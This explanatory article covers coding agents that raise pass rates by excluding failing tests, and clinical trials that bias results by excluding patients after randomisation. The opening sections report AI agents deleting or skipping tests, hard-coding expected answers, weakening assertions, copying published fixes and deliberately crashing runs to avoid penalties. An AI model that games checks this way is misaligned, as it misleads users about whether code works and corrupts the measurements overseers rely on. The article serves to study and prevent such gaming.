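# Stopping coding agents from passing checks by excluding the cases that fail

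## What does it mean to pass a check by excluding the cases that fail?

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and repairs software with little step-by-step help from a person. Users and developers judge much of its work by running automatic tests and checking what share pass. An agent can raise that share by improving the code, or by excluding the failing tests so that they count as neither passes nor failures. The people who evaluate and train agents can also exclude whole attempts that went wrong, sometimes without noticing. Medical researchers have long dealt with a similar problem, since a drug looks better when the patients who did badly on it drop out of the analysis.

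### Coding agents and their tests

A coding agent consists of a language model and a surrounding program, the harness, that lets the model act on a computer. *FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small agent from Microsoft Research whose harness is simple enough to follow step by step. The model receives a written description of a bug and access to a copy of the project. Its five tools let it read a file, write a file, edit a file, search for files by name, and run a command. When the model requests a tool, the harness executes the request and sends back the output. The attempt ends when the model replies without requesting a tool. A grading program then collects the agent's changes and runs the task's tests on the result. A run is one attempt at one task, from start to final score.

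A test is a short piece of code that runs part of a program and checks the result against the right answer. A test for a function that recognises prime numbers might call it with 7 and require the answer "true". The line that states this requirement is called an assertion. A project's tests together form its test suite, and a program called a test runner runs them and reports how many pass and fail. Tasks for coding agents normally come with some tests that fail on the broken code and should pass once the bug is fixed. They also come with tests that already pass and should continue to pass, to catch fixes that break something else.

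For a user, the totals are often the main evidence that the work is sound. For *Measuring Coding Agent Misalignment in the Wild* (2026), the Docent Team at the research lab Transluce used a language model to review 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. The paper gives the example of a harmful false report that leads a user to merge a change (add it to the shared version of the project) believing that the tests had passed. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) argues that human oversight of long-running coding agents ends up depending only on the test suite.

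The same totals produce scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that developers use to compare systems. SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known benchmarks for coding agents, has 500 tasks drawn from real bug reports in 12 open-source projects, and an agent's score is the share of tasks it solves. The grader counts tests within each task and then counts tasks or runs across the benchmark, and cases can go missing from either count.

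Developers also use tests to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, and each attempt gets a numerical reward. The training procedure then adjusts the model to do more of whatever preceded a high reward. Tests suit this purpose because developers can build and run them automatically in very large numbers, as the Qwen Team at Alibaba points out in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). In *SWE-Master* (2026), a training recipe for coding agents, the basic reward is 1 if the final code passes every test of both sorts and 0 otherwise. The KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) also reserves the full score for code that passes every test, but adds a smaller reward for passing some of them.

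### Reward hacking, and where exclusion fits in it

Users want working software, and a passing test suite is only a stand-in for it. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, treats this as one instance of a general pattern in machine learning, where developers reward what they can measure, which tracks only part of what they care about. Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure without doing what its designers meant to reward.

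The definition applies regardless of what the model intends. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) explicitly takes this approach to evaluations. It sets aside whether a model broke a stated rule or should have known better, because any solution the evaluator did not intend can leave the score measuring something other than what the evaluator meant to measure. This is a sensible starting point for exclusion too, because in many of the interesting cases the agent breaks no rule.

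Suppose a project has 200 tests and the code passes 180 of them. The pass rate is 180/200, or 90%. If the agent now deletes the 20 tests that fail, the runner reports 180 passes out of 180, or 100%. The code has not changed by a single character. An agent has other ways to reach 100%, and they leave different totals behind:

| What the agent does about the 20 failures | Passed | Counted | Pass rate |
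|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 180 | 200 | 90% |
| Repairs the code | 200 | 200 | 100% |
| Hard-codes the 20 expected answers | 200 | 200 | 100% |
| Weakens the 20 assertions | 200 | 200 | 100% |
| Copies in somebody else's fix | 200 | 200 | 100% |
| Deletes the 20 tests | 180 | 180 | 100% |

Hard-coding means writing code that recognises the tested inputs and returns the outputs that pass. Zhao and colleagues found agents that had memorised the tests in lookup tables instead of writing a real implementation. Kim and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which a patch to a matrix calculation sent every matrix with five or more rows down a different code path because the reported bug began to show at exactly that size. Weakening an assertion means editing the test so that it accepts wrong answers. A looked-up solution may be good code, but the agent did not work it out. In one run in *The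 Verification Horizon*, the agent identified the published change that had fixed the bug and requested its text from GitHub, where the project keeps its code.

All of these change the result of a counted case, whereas exclusion changes which cases are counted. As the table's third column shows, anyone who knew beforehand that 200 tests were due, and divides by 200, still gets 90% after the deletion. The 200 is the planned denominator, the number of cases fixed before any result is in. Using it is a strong defence against exclusion but no defence against hard-coding, which leaves all 200 tests in place and passing. It also helps only those who know it, because 180 out of 180 looks like a healthy project with 180 tests to a reader who sees only the final line.

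How much an agent gains by excluding failing cases depends on the scoring rule. Under a percentage score, each deletion helps a little, and removing 10 of the 20 failures gives 180/190, or about 94.7%. Under the all-or-nothing reward of *SWE-Master*, a grader that used the agent's copy of the suite would still give 0 after 19 deletions, when the pass rate is 99.4%, and would give 1 only after the twentieth.

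The line between excluding a test and weakening it is not always clear. An agent can remove a test's assertion but leave the rest of the test in place. The runner still counts the test and reports a pass, so the test is classed as weakened, but the effect on the user is the same as if it had been removed. Published classifications also draw their lines in different places. Kim and colleagues have separate codes for disabling an existing test, weakening one, special-casing the reported example and retrieving the fix. The Qwen Team groups disabled tests, loosened assertions and rewritten expected outputs as "test-oracle tampering", and puts changes to the selection of tests in another category. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses one category for any direct modification of the tests. A published rate of "test tampering" is therefore not a rate of exclusion, and readers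 often can't calculate the exclusion rate from it.

### Three places where cases leave the count

Coding agents sometimes delete failing tests. Zhong and colleagues quote a developer whose assistant, faced with failing tests, "just casually deleted my test file". An agent can also add a skip marker, an annotation that makes the test runner skip a test or expect it to fail, or it can set the runner to run only part of the suite. Similarly, an agent that analyses an experiment can discard the rows that spoil the result. Whether excluding tests affects an official score depends on whose copy of the tests the grader uses. In the benchmark runs that Kim and colleagues examined, the grader replaced some test files with its own versions, so edits to those files had no effect, but edits to other test files remained during grading. A user at home generally has no second copy of the tests to restore.

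A large evaluation involves thousands of runs, and some of them end in a crash, a lost connection or output that the grading program cannot read. Somebody has to decide whether to count such a run as a failure or remove it, and often that was a programmer writing an error handler. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, read the code of 50 popular repositories for training and evaluating agents. None displayed the number of failed, errored or skipped runs next to its headline score. They split one repository in two, and of the resulting 51 entries, 31 dropped failures with no visible counter, 11 absorbed them silently into the score, and 9 logged them somewhere away from the score. Nothing here suggests that anyone meant to inflate a model's score, but a reader who sees only the score, like someone who sees 180 out of 180, cannot tell whether any cases were left out.

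Developers exclude some runs from training. When the isolated machine on which an agent was due to work fails to start, *SWE-Master* masks the run, leaving it out of the update so that it earns neither reward nor penalty. A zero could act as a penalty, because the training method compares runs on the same task, and a zero alongside a success pushes the model away from whatever it did in the failed run. Masking doesn't raise any published percentage, but it changes which runs the model learns from. It can also be exploited, because an agent that can execute any code can cause every kind of breakdown that a faulty server can, as *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) points out. If the training system masks breakdowns without checking whether the agent caused them, an agent heading for a zero does better by crashing the run.

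### Why a ban would not work

Some cases should not count, or should not count in their original form, so the simple remedy of forbidding all exclusions fails.

Tests go out of date. If a user asks an agent to remove a feature, the agent has to remove the tests for that feature too. *FrogNano* describes a related case in SymPy, a mathematics library, where an old test required an error when someone asked for the minimum of no numbers. The correct fix deliberately removed that error, so correct code would have failed the old test. Rewriting the test was right, as Kim and colleagues state in the instructions for their automatic reviewer. A user may also not intend to run every test on a given occasion. In a session that the Docent Team uses as a model of accurate reporting, an agent ran the same reduced suite that its user had run earlier, and told the user that 256 tests had passed and 8 had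 been left out.

Failures can also come from the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agent works, and not from the model. When the KwaiKAT Team audited a sample of early training runs, about 16% contained at least one such failure. Disks had filled up to around 95%, and the resulting slowdowns caused time-outs that spoiled 6–7% of all runs. A separate fault corrupted the grading of another 6–7% of samples and effectively reversed their rewards. Counting these failures against the agent would have penalized it for faults it didn't cause. The team mainly responded by repairing the sandbox, which brought the error rate below 2%. Repair is better than any exclusion rule where it is possible, but some infrastructure failures usually remain.

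A good reason for excluding a case can look like a merely convenient one, and people tend to look for reasons only after a bad result. For example, a fault that reverses rewards creates false passes as well as false failures. Engineers who look for broken environments only among the failed runs will throw out the false failures and keep the false passes, even though each exclusion is justified. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) describes a more careful practice. Its evaluators repeated any run whose outcome was determined by the test setup, and recorded the new run beside the one it replaced. Some of their email tasks contained a hazard that appeared only after the agent had written to somebody. When an agent never wrote, they treated that as the agent's own outcome and not as a fault in the environment.

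An exclusion that seems technical can still bias a result. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) tests whether AI reviewers use less text, and so cost less, when the code they review is in better condition. In a pilot, dropping the review sessions that had been cut off before finishing increased the estimated effect for the reviewing model concerned from −0.089 to −0.110, in favour of the researchers' hypothesis. The researchers kept sessions that a safeguard had stopped partway, reasoning that an agent going round in circles over difficult code incurs a real cost. The main study excluded 28 of its 1,395 runs under criteria they had set in advance.

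Clinical trialists have faced this choice the longest. In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients by chance to a treatment or a comparison group. Some patients then stop taking the drug, miss appointments or turn out not to have had the disease. An analyst who leaves them out may be leaving out people whom the drug harmed or failed to help, which would make the drug look better than it is, just as the 180 surviving tests do for the code. Trialists therefore use intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps patients in their assigned group whatever happens later, and they write down their exclusion rules before they see any results. AI research has already adopted parts of this approach. *ETA* (2026), a paper on agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings, requires researchers to fix both the exclusion rules and the main denominator before they see results. If they have promised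 to count every run they launch, a run that later proves contaminated stays in the denominator, and they may report the figure without it only as a diagnostic.

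## Why do clinical trials count every patient they assigned to a treatment?

A trial can show that a drug works only if its two groups of patients would have fared about equally well without the drug. When doctors choose who receives a new treatment, they tend to spoil this comparison, for instance by picking patients who look strong enough to tolerate it. Random assignment prevents this by spreading age, smoking habits and severity of disease roughly evenly across the groups, along with characteristics that nobody has measured. Researchers can then attribute a later difference in deaths to the treatment, as McCoy explains in *Understanding the Intention-to-treat Principle in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2017). The groups still differ a little by chance, but statistical tests allow for that.

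*Bias in treatment assignment in controlled clinical trials*, a 1983 survey of 145 papers on heart-attack treatments, found that at least one characteristic that predicts survival was out of balance between the groups in 58.1% of the studies without random assignment. The figure was 26.7% where researchers randomised but did not conceal the next assignment from the recruiting doctors, and 14.0% where they did both. Chance alone would produce some imbalances at the threshold the survey used.

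Random assignment balances the groups at the start, but the treatment can then affect who stays. If a drug makes some patients ill and they stop taking it, similar patients on the placebo don't have that reason to stop. Removing the patients who stopped therefore leaves a hardier group on the drug than on the placebo. Excluding patients before assignment doesn't cause this problem because it narrows both groups alike. It only limits which kinds of patients the result applies to.

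### Who belongs in the analysis

Intention-to-treat analysis keeps all patients in their assigned groups. The tutorial *Intention‐to‐treat analyses and missing outcome data* splits this into two requirements, comparing patients as assigned and measuring the outcome for all of them. Joseph Bell used the approach as early as 1941, when he tested a whooping cough vaccine on two groups of children. He knew some families would refuse the injection and others would get a vaccine elsewhere. Furberg (2009) recounts in the James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data* that Bell compared the groups as first drawn because he saw no way to separate vaccinated from unvaccinated children without destroying the randomness of the selection.

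Per-protocol analysis keeps only the patients who followed the trial's rules, typically those who took enough of the assigned treatment. McCoy illustrates the problem with an imaginary trial of 200 heart patients. All of them receive medicines, and half are also assigned to have an operation after a six-week wait. The operation has no effect. In each group, 30 patients die within a year, 15 of them in the first three weeks. A per-protocol analysis drops the 15 who died while waiting for surgery, which leaves 15 deaths among 85 patients, or about 18%, against 30% in the other group. The operation therefore appears to cut the risk of death by 41%. An intention-to-treat analysis counts all 100 patients assigned to each group, so the death rate is 30% in both and the operation shows no benefit.

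Researchers made much the same mistake in a real trial of surgery for narrowed neck arteries, reported in 1970. They left out 5 patients who died and 10 who suffered permanent damage after the operation, and concluded that surgery reduced the risk of further strokes, warning attacks or death by 26% (p = 0.02). The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the treatment had no effect, and researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05. When Sackett and Gent reanalysed the trial by intention to treat in 1979, the reduction fell to 17% and the p-value rose to 0.09.

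"Modified" intention-to-treat analysis has no fixed meaning. *Using modified intention-to-treat as a principal stratum estimator* (Kahan, White and colleagues, 2023) applies the term to analyses that leave out patients who never began their assigned treatment. Other trialists also drop patients who had no measurement after the start, or who turned out not to have the disease. *Modified versus standard intention-to-treat reporting* classed 56 trials as modified, but only 24 of their reports used that word. The other 32 reports called the analysis intention-to-treat but described departures from it. A reader therefore can't rely on the label and has to check how many patients a trial assigned and how many it analysed.

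### How much an exclusion changes the result

The bias from excluding patients follows from a short calculation. Give each patient a number Y, which is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise, and a number K, which is 1 if the analyst keeps the patient and 0 otherwise. The average of K over all patients is the share kept, P(kept). The death rate among the kept patients is the number of deaths among them divided by the number of patients kept. Dividing both of these by the total number of patients gives:

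mean among those kept = mean(K × Y) / mean(K)

The covariance of two quantities measures how far they rise and fall together. By definition, the covariance of K and Y is mean(K × Y) − mean(K) × mean(Y). Dividing it by mean(K) leaves the death rate among the kept patients minus the death rate among all of them:

mean among those kept − mean among all = Cov(outcome, kept) / P(kept)

This is arithmetic, so it holds for any group and any reason for exclusion. If exclusion is unrelated to the outcome, the covariance is zero and the death rate stays the same, however many patients the analyst removes. The bias also equals the share of patients removed multiplied by the difference in mean outcome (kept minus removed), which is often easier to work with.

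Suppose a trial gives a useless drug to 1,000 patients and a placebo to another 1,000, and 100 patients die in each group. After the trial, someone excludes 30 of the patients who died on the drug as "ineligible". The death rate on the drug falls from 10% to 70/970, or 7.2%. In the formula, mean(K × Y) is 0.07 and mean(K) × mean(Y) is 0.097, so the covariance is −0.027. Dividing by 0.97 gives a bias of −2.8 percentage points. The drug now seems to prevent more than a quarter of deaths, and a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.03.

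Removing 30 patients from the placebo group as well does not necessarily correct the bias. If those 30 are a typical mix, about 3 of them died, and the placebo group's death rate stays at 10% (97/970). The comparison is accurate only if the exclusions bias both groups' rates equally, and excluding the same number of patients from each group does not guarantee that.

A larger trial doesn't help either. With 10,000 patients in each group and the same proportions, the bias is still 2.8 points but the random error is only about a third as large, so the false result looks more certain. *Statistical Considerations in the Intent-to-Treat Principle* accordingly warns that exclusions after randomisation inflate the rate of false positives, especially in large studies. Survey researchers face the same problem when the people who answer differ from those who don't. *Big data, big problems* (2021) sets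 out their version of the formula, which the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published in 2018:

error = correlation between outcome and inclusion × √((1 − f)/f) × standard deviation of the outcome

Here f is the share included. The two versions are equivalent because a covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and K has standard deviation √(f(1 − f)). *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) quotes Meng's summary of the danger: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

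The formula also explains why the pass rate rises from 90% to 100% when an agent deletes 20 failing tests out of 200. The agent removes a tenth of the tests, and the pass rates of the kept and removed tests differ by 100 percentage points, so the overall rate rises by 10 points. A single pass rate has no comparison group, so a similar bias in a second group can't cancel the increase.

### The Anturane Reinfarction Trial

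In September 1975 researchers began a trial of sulfinpyrazone, a gout drug that Ciba-Geigy sold as Anturane. The drug also affects platelets, the blood cells that start clots, and the researchers hoped it would protect people who had survived a heart attack 25 to 35 days earlier. Patients were randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors were supposed to know which they were taking. In February 1978 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published an interim result showing 48.5% fewer cardiac deaths on the drug (p = 0.018), almost entirely because of a fall in sudden deaths. The journal published the final report in January 1980 with a supportive editorial. By then an advisory committee had recommended approving the drug to prevent sudden death in the first six months after a heart attack, although this was not the trial's planned outcome.

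The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused approval in April 1980. Robert Temple, who audited the deaths for the agency, published its critique with his colleague Pledger that December. Temple (2018), in *Data Quality*, describes the trial, which had several distinguished review panels, as carefully designed in many respects. He found that its two main faults were in how the investigators excluded patients and how they classified deaths.

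The investigators had removed 71 of the 1,629 patients as ineligible, in similar numbers from each group. Counting deaths from any cause, the removals had this effect:

| Patients | Deaths on sulfinpyrazone | Deaths on placebo | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All randomised | 74/813 (9.1%) | 89/816 (10.9%) | 0.20 |
| Removed as ineligible | 10/38 (26.3%) | 4/33 (12.1%) | |
| Remaining | 64/775 (8.3%) | 85/783 (10.9%) | 0.07 |

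The patients removed from the placebo group died at about the same rate as those who stayed, so the placebo group's death rate hardly changed. Those removed from the drug group died at more than three times the rate of those who stayed. Removing under 5% of the drug group increased the apparent benefit from 1.8 to 2.6 percentage points.

Temple concentrates on cardiac deaths. The investigators reported 62 on placebo and 43 on the drug (p = 0.058). These figures omit nine patients whom the investigators excluded as ineligible only after they had died, one from the placebo group and eight from the drug group. Three had not been taking their tablets. The other six had another illness, had entered the trial too late after their heart attack, or had failed some other entry condition. Including all nine gives 63 deaths on placebo and 51 on the drug, and raises the p-value above 0.2. Temple calls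 these removals "ridiculous" because there was no good reason to check a patient's eligibility only after the patient had died.

The trial also excluded deaths in the first seven days of treatment, before the drug could act, and deaths more than seven days after a patient stopped treatment. This exclusion had a plausible medical reason, and it removed somewhat more deaths from the placebo group than from the drug group, so it did not create the apparent benefit. Judging exclusions only by their number would have led the FDA to focus on the wrong ones.

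The finding on sudden death depended on the cause assigned to each death. The investigators reported 24 early sudden deaths on placebo and 6 on the drug. After Temple reviewed about half of all the deaths, the counts were 18 and 11. In one pair of cases, a patient on the drug died 26 days after a second heart attack, and the recorded cause was the heart attack. A patient on placebo died 20 days after a second heart attack, and the recorded cause was sudden death. These patients stayed in the count but their results changed, much as when an agent weakens a test without deleting it. Temple reviewed the deaths alone and knew which treatment each patient had received, so his count isn't a neutral estimate. He used it only to show that the classification was unreliable.

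Temple does not know how the bias arose. He could not establish whether the people who classified the deaths knew which treatment each patient had received, and an analyst who might have explained died in a car accident while the FDA was uncovering the problems. Even honest reviewers can disagree about eligibility. An independent group that later reviewed the deaths judged 19 of the dead patients ineligible, while the investigators had found 14. Temple concludes that we should insist on a full account of every randomised patient. Trial statisticians were reaching a similar view at the time. May, DeMets and colleagues (1981) warned in *The randomized clinical trial* that bias at the analysis stage can matter as much as bias in choosing patients.

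### Patients who took their placebo

Excluding people who didn't take their medicine sounds more reasonable than excluding people because they died. The Coronary Drug Project showed why this is also unsafe. The trial enrolled 8,341 men who had survived a heart attack and compared several drugs with a placebo. One of the drugs was clofibrate, which lowers blood fats. Furberg gives the share of men who died within five years:

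| Patients | Clofibrate | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18.2% | 19.4% |
| Took at least 80% of their pills | 15.0% | 15.1% |
| Took less than 80% | 24.6% | 28.2% |

In both the clofibrate and placebo groups, men who took their pills faithfully did far better than men who did not. Since the placebo was inactive, the pills can hardly be the reason. An analyst who saw only the clofibrate column might still conclude that the drug saves men who take it. Comparing the faithful clofibrate patients with the whole placebo group would have turned a difference of 1.2 points into one of 4.4.

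The difference barely changed when the investigators adjusted for 40 characteristics recorded at the start. They had also screened for reliability beforehand, admitting only men who took at least 80% of their placebo pills during a two-month test period. The Aspirin Myocardial Infarction Study later found a similar pattern. Among patients assigned to placebo, 5.1% of those who reliably took their pills died, compared with 22.0% of those who did not.

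*Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (Murray and Hernán, 2018) challenges trialists' decades-long use of this result as proof that no adjustment can make a per-protocol analysis valid. The paper uses inverse-probability weighting and health information from the men's visits every four months, which the original adjustment had ignored. The weighting gives extra weight to patients who kept to a level of pill-taking that their health records made unlikely, so that they stand in for similar patients who changed. Murray and Hernán's 2016 reanalysis had already reduced the gap between placebo patients who took their pills faithfully and those who didn't from 10.9 points to 2.5, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.1 to 7.0. The main 2018 estimate was 0.01 points, but its interval, from −12.2 to 13.2, was too wide to rule out the original gap by itself.

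The reanalyses suggest that many men stopped taking their pills because their health was already failing. They also show that adjustment can work when researchers have measured the relevant factors repeatedly. Without such records, an analyst still can't tell whether the patients who kept taking their pills in one group are comparable to those in the other.

A trial of two beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart, shows how misleading it can be to count only the patients who stay on treatment. About the same number of patients stopped treatment in each group. Among those who continued, 3.4% died on the beta-blocker propranolol and 11.2% on placebo, which looks like a large benefit. But among those who stopped, 15.9% of the propranolol patients died, compared with 12.5% of the placebo patients. The patients who stopped taking propranolol were apparently sicker than those who stopped taking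 the placebo.

### How large the bias is in practice

*The effects of excluding patients from the analysis in randomised controlled trials* (Nüesch, Trelle and colleagues, 2009) examined how much exclusions usually matter, using 167 trials of treatments for osteoarthritis pain, grouped into 14 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of several trials). Only 39 trials had clearly analysed every patient. Another 114 had excluded a median of 7.2% of their patients, and the reports of the remaining 14 were unclear.

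On average, the trials with exclusions, counting the 14 unclear ones, showed a benefit 0.13 standard deviations of the pain score larger than the trials without. That is a quarter to a half of the typical effect of an osteoarthritis treatment. However, the confidence interval ran from a benefit 0.29 larger to one 0.04 smaller, so the average difference could be zero. The variation between treatments was much clearer. Trials with exclusions showed a benefit 0.82 larger for the supplement chondroitin, but 0.35 smaller for anti-inflammatory creams and gels. A reader who knows that a trial excluded patients therefore can't correct its result by subtracting a standard amount.

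These figures compare different trials, and the trials that excluded patients tended to be older and may have had other weaknesses. *Extension of the Composite Quality Score (CQS) as an appraisal tool* reports a 2015 study by Abraha and colleagues that found effects about 20% larger in trials that departed from intention-to-treat analysis. The same caution applies to that study.

Tierney and Stewart (2004), in *Investigating patient exclusion bias in meta-analysis*, obtained the original patient records from 133 cancer trials and analysed the trials with and without the excluded patients. The trial investigators had excluded patients in 92 of the trials, up to 38% of those randomised, and tended to exclude more from the treatment group. Restoring these patients did not consistently shift individual trial results in either direction, but across the 14 meta-analyses of these trials, the exclusions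 tended to favour the newer treatment (p = 0.03).

The effect was mostly small. The main exception was chemotherapy for soft tissue sarcoma, a cancer of tissues such as muscle and fat. *Individual Participant Data (IPD) Meta-analyses of Randomised Controlled Trials* (Tierney, Vale and colleagues, 2015) reports the results as hazard ratios, which compare death rates in two groups, with values below 1 favouring the treatment. The hazard ratio was 0.85 (p = 0.06) among the patients the investigators had analysed and 0.90 (p = 0.16) among all patients with records. The estimated reduction in the death rate therefore fell from 15% to 10%, enough to affect a doctor's view of a toxic treatment with borderline evidence.

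Trials should count everyone because nobody can tell from a published result whether exclusions did great harm. In the cancer trials they usually didn't, but there were exceptions.

### What counting everyone costs

Intention-to-treat analysis understates what a drug does for people who take it. Suppose a drug halves the risk of death from 10% to 5%, but 30% of the patients assigned to it never take a dose. If those patients still have a 10% risk, the death rate in the drug group is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 10%, or 6.5%. The trial then shows a 35% reduction instead of 50%. Researchers need roughly twice as many patients to detect the smaller difference as reliably. Side effects also look rarer, because patients who never take the drug can't have them.

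The lower figure correctly estimates the effect of assigning people to the drug, given how many of them take it. A health service deciding whether to offer the drug may want that estimate, particularly if people stop because the drug is unpleasant, but a patient who intends to take every pill wants to know the effect of taking it. Trialists now call the precise quantity a study sets out to estimate its estimand, and they try to choose it before deciding which patients to count.

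Dilution usually errs on the safe side, because it makes a working drug look less effective. It does the opposite in a non-inferiority trial, which aims to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one. If many patients in both groups stop treatment, the groups become more alike, and an inferior drug can look adequate. A per-protocol analysis doesn't reliably fix this, since the patients who remain may again differ between the groups.

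Analysts also can't count an outcome that nobody measured. They can fill the gap with an estimate, but *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for planning trials, warns that this avoids bias only under strong assumptions about the missing data. It is better to find the patients and collect their outcomes. In COMPANION, a trial of implanted heart devices, 26% of the patients assigned to drugs alone withdrew, compared with 6–7% of those assigned to a device, partly because regulators approved the devices during the trial and patients wanted one. The investigators asked the patients who had withdrawn for consent to collect their outcomes, and eventually established the survival status of 96% of the drug group.

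## When may a trial exclude someone, and who decides?

Trials sometimes enrol people by mistake. A clinic misreads a test or a doctor overlooks a second illness, and staff notice only after assigning the patient to a treatment. Strict intention-to-treat analysis keeps such a patient, even one who never had the disease. Regulators allow some exclusions after assignment, under conditions that make it hard to improve the result by choosing whom to exclude.

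### Conditions for a safe exclusion

The FDA issued E9, an international guideline on trial statistics, in 1998. Under E9, excluding patients who failed an entry requirement carries no risk of bias only if staff measured the requirement before assigning treatments, can detect violations completely objectively, check every patient equally closely for them, and exclude everyone found to have violated that requirement.

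A treatment can't affect something that staff measured before assigning it. Ineligible patients should therefore be about as common, and about as sick, in one group as in the other, so removing all of them leaves a fair comparison. Removing only some of them can bias it. In the earlier example of a useless drug, 100 of the 1,000 patients in each group died. Suppose that 100 patients in each group, including 10 of those who died, were ineligible. Excluding all of them leaves the death rate at 10% (90/900). If staff check eligibility only for the patients who died on the drug, they exclude 10 and its death rate falls to 9.1% (90/990). All ten exclusions are correct under the trial's rules, yet they make the drug look slightly useful. The Anturane investigators made a similar mistake when they excluded patients as ineligible after those patients had died.

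E9 also recommends that researchers define in the protocol, the trial's master plan, whose data the main analysis will include. They can write a more detailed statistical plan later, but they should finish it before breaking the blind (learning who received which treatment) and record both dates. If the entry criteria need to change partway through, researchers should make the change while still blind and publish it as an amendment to the protocol.

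It also helps if the people who apply the rules don't know the outcomes. Suppose a drug cuts deaths from 20 in 100 to 10 in 100, and a reviewer who doesn't know who got which treatment finds a reason to exclude half the dead patients in each group. The death rates become 10/90 (11.1%) and 5/95 (5.3%), so the difference shrinks from 10 points to about 6. Even-handed exclusions can't make a useless drug look effective in this way, but they can distort the size of a real effect. A reviewer who sees outcomes or side effects may also guess the treatment.

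Some decisions need judgement, such as whether a patient died of a heart attack. Trials often give these to an adjudication committee, whose members review the medical records without knowing which treatment the patient received. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* recommends that a protocol describe the committee's membership and duties, and state whether the people who assess outcomes and analyse data will know the treatment assignments.

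Excluding patients for a reason that arises after assignment is riskier, but it can still be acceptable. *The estimands framework* (Kahan, Hindley and colleagues, 2024) describes FLO-ELA, a trial of two ways to manage fluids during emergency bowel surgery. Surgeons cancel some operations after assignment because the patient becomes too ill or the problem resolves. These patients never receive the fluids, so including them only dilutes the result. Leaving them out is fair if the assignment doesn't influence who has surgery. This is an assumption, because doctors in FLO-ELA know the assignment, but surgeons are unlikely to cancel an emergency operation because of how fluids would be managed. Under E9, a trial may also exclude patients who never start their treatment, provided that knowing the assignment could not have influenced the decision to start.

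### What to do with ineligible patients

BREATHE tested the antibiotic azithromycin in 347 children and adolescents with HIV and chronic lung disease in Zimbabwe and Malawi. To enter, participants needed a lung-function score below a set limit, and the score depended on height. After enrolment ended, the researchers noticed that some heights were inconsistent because screening centres in one country had used different models of measuring equipment. They recalculated the scores with better measurements and found that 11 participants had been above the limit.

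The investigators first suggested withdrawing the 11 participants. Two oversight committees advised keeping them in the main analysis and running a second analysis without them. *Exclusion of enrolled participants in randomised controlled trials* (Rehman, Ferrand and colleagues, 2020) gives the reasons. Lung function varies during the day, so a participant just above the limit in the morning might have qualified in the afternoon. Azithromycin is safe enough that continuing treatment posed little danger. Keeping the participants also preserved the sample size, and doctors in ordinary practice will make similar measurement errors when deciding whom to treat.

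There are also good arguments for exclusion. If ineligible patients respond less to a drug, including them makes a useful treatment look weaker. They can also make the results more variable, so excluding them may help the trial detect an effect. A patient may also need to stop treatment at once for safety. If an uninfected person enters a trial of a drug for an infection, Rehman and colleagues recommend both withdrawing and excluding them. That case is much clearer than BREATHE, where the entry limit was a somewhat arbitrary point on a continuous scale.

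Including or excluding the 11 participants hardly mattered in BREATHE. Azithromycin did not improve lung function in either analysis. The estimated difference from placebo was 0.06 standard deviations with them (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.21) and 0.07 without them (−0.08 to 0.23), and both intervals include zero. Publishing both results lets readers see this and takes little work. When the two results disagree, readers need to know which analysis the researchers chose as the main one before they saw either result.

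Rehman and colleagues leave the final decision on exclusions to the senior investigators, who should consult the oversight committees and ignore the sponsor's interests. They expect little bias as long as the investigators decide before finalising the statistical plan. That is too optimistic for a trial in which everyone can see who receives which treatment, because the investigators may know much about the results long before they finish the plan.

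### The SHINE trial

SHINE was a trial of this kind. Doctors sometimes need to put a breathing tube into a newborn's windpipe (intubation), and the first attempt often fails. The trial, at two hospitals in Melbourne, tested whether blowing warm, moist air and oxygen through the baby's nose during the procedure would help. Success meant placing the tube on the first attempt without the baby's heart rate or blood oxygen falling too far. The air came through visible prongs, so the doctors could see which babies were receiving the treatment.

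The first baby entered the trial on 16 November 2018, according to its entry in the Australian and New Zealand trial registry, *Stabilisation with Nasal High Flow for Intubation of Neonates* (ANZCTR, 2018). On 29 October 2020, the steering committee that ran the trial asked its independent monitoring board, two specialists in newborn care and a statistician, for advice on excluding babies after they had been assigned a treatment. The committee showed the board three cases with the babies' identities removed, and the board did not know which treatment each baby had received or how the intubation had gone. On 19 February 2021, two months before the last baby entered, the committee agreed five grounds for exclusion, which Hodgson, Manley and colleagues (2021) list in *The SHINE trial*.

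Two of the grounds concern facts that existed before assignment: the baby did not meet an inclusion criterion, or met an exclusion criterion such as an abdominal wall defect. A third covers babies whom staff had assigned in error and who never had an intubation. In the other two, parents withdrew consent, or they had been unavailable before an emergency and declined consent when the researchers asked afterwards.

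The consent rules can't meet E9's conditions, because parents who are asked for consent after the procedure may know that it went badly, and that could affect their answer. The trial is still ethically required to respect a refusal, even though doing so falls short of the statistical ideal.

Because the board was blind, its members could not shape the rules to favour one treatment. Bias could still enter when investigators chose which cases to show the board or applied the rules later, since they could see the treatments and outcomes. Hodgson and colleagues describe blinding only for the board. However, most of the grounds for exclusion, such as whether a baby has an abdominal wall defect, leave little room for discretion.

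The Bottom Line's *SHINE*, an appraisal of the published trial, notes that assessors judged the outcome independently from video. They may not have been blind to the treatment, because the camera gave a clear view of the baby's face and the prongs were probably visible. The video also showed the oxygen monitor, which limited how far an assessor's expectations could affect the result.

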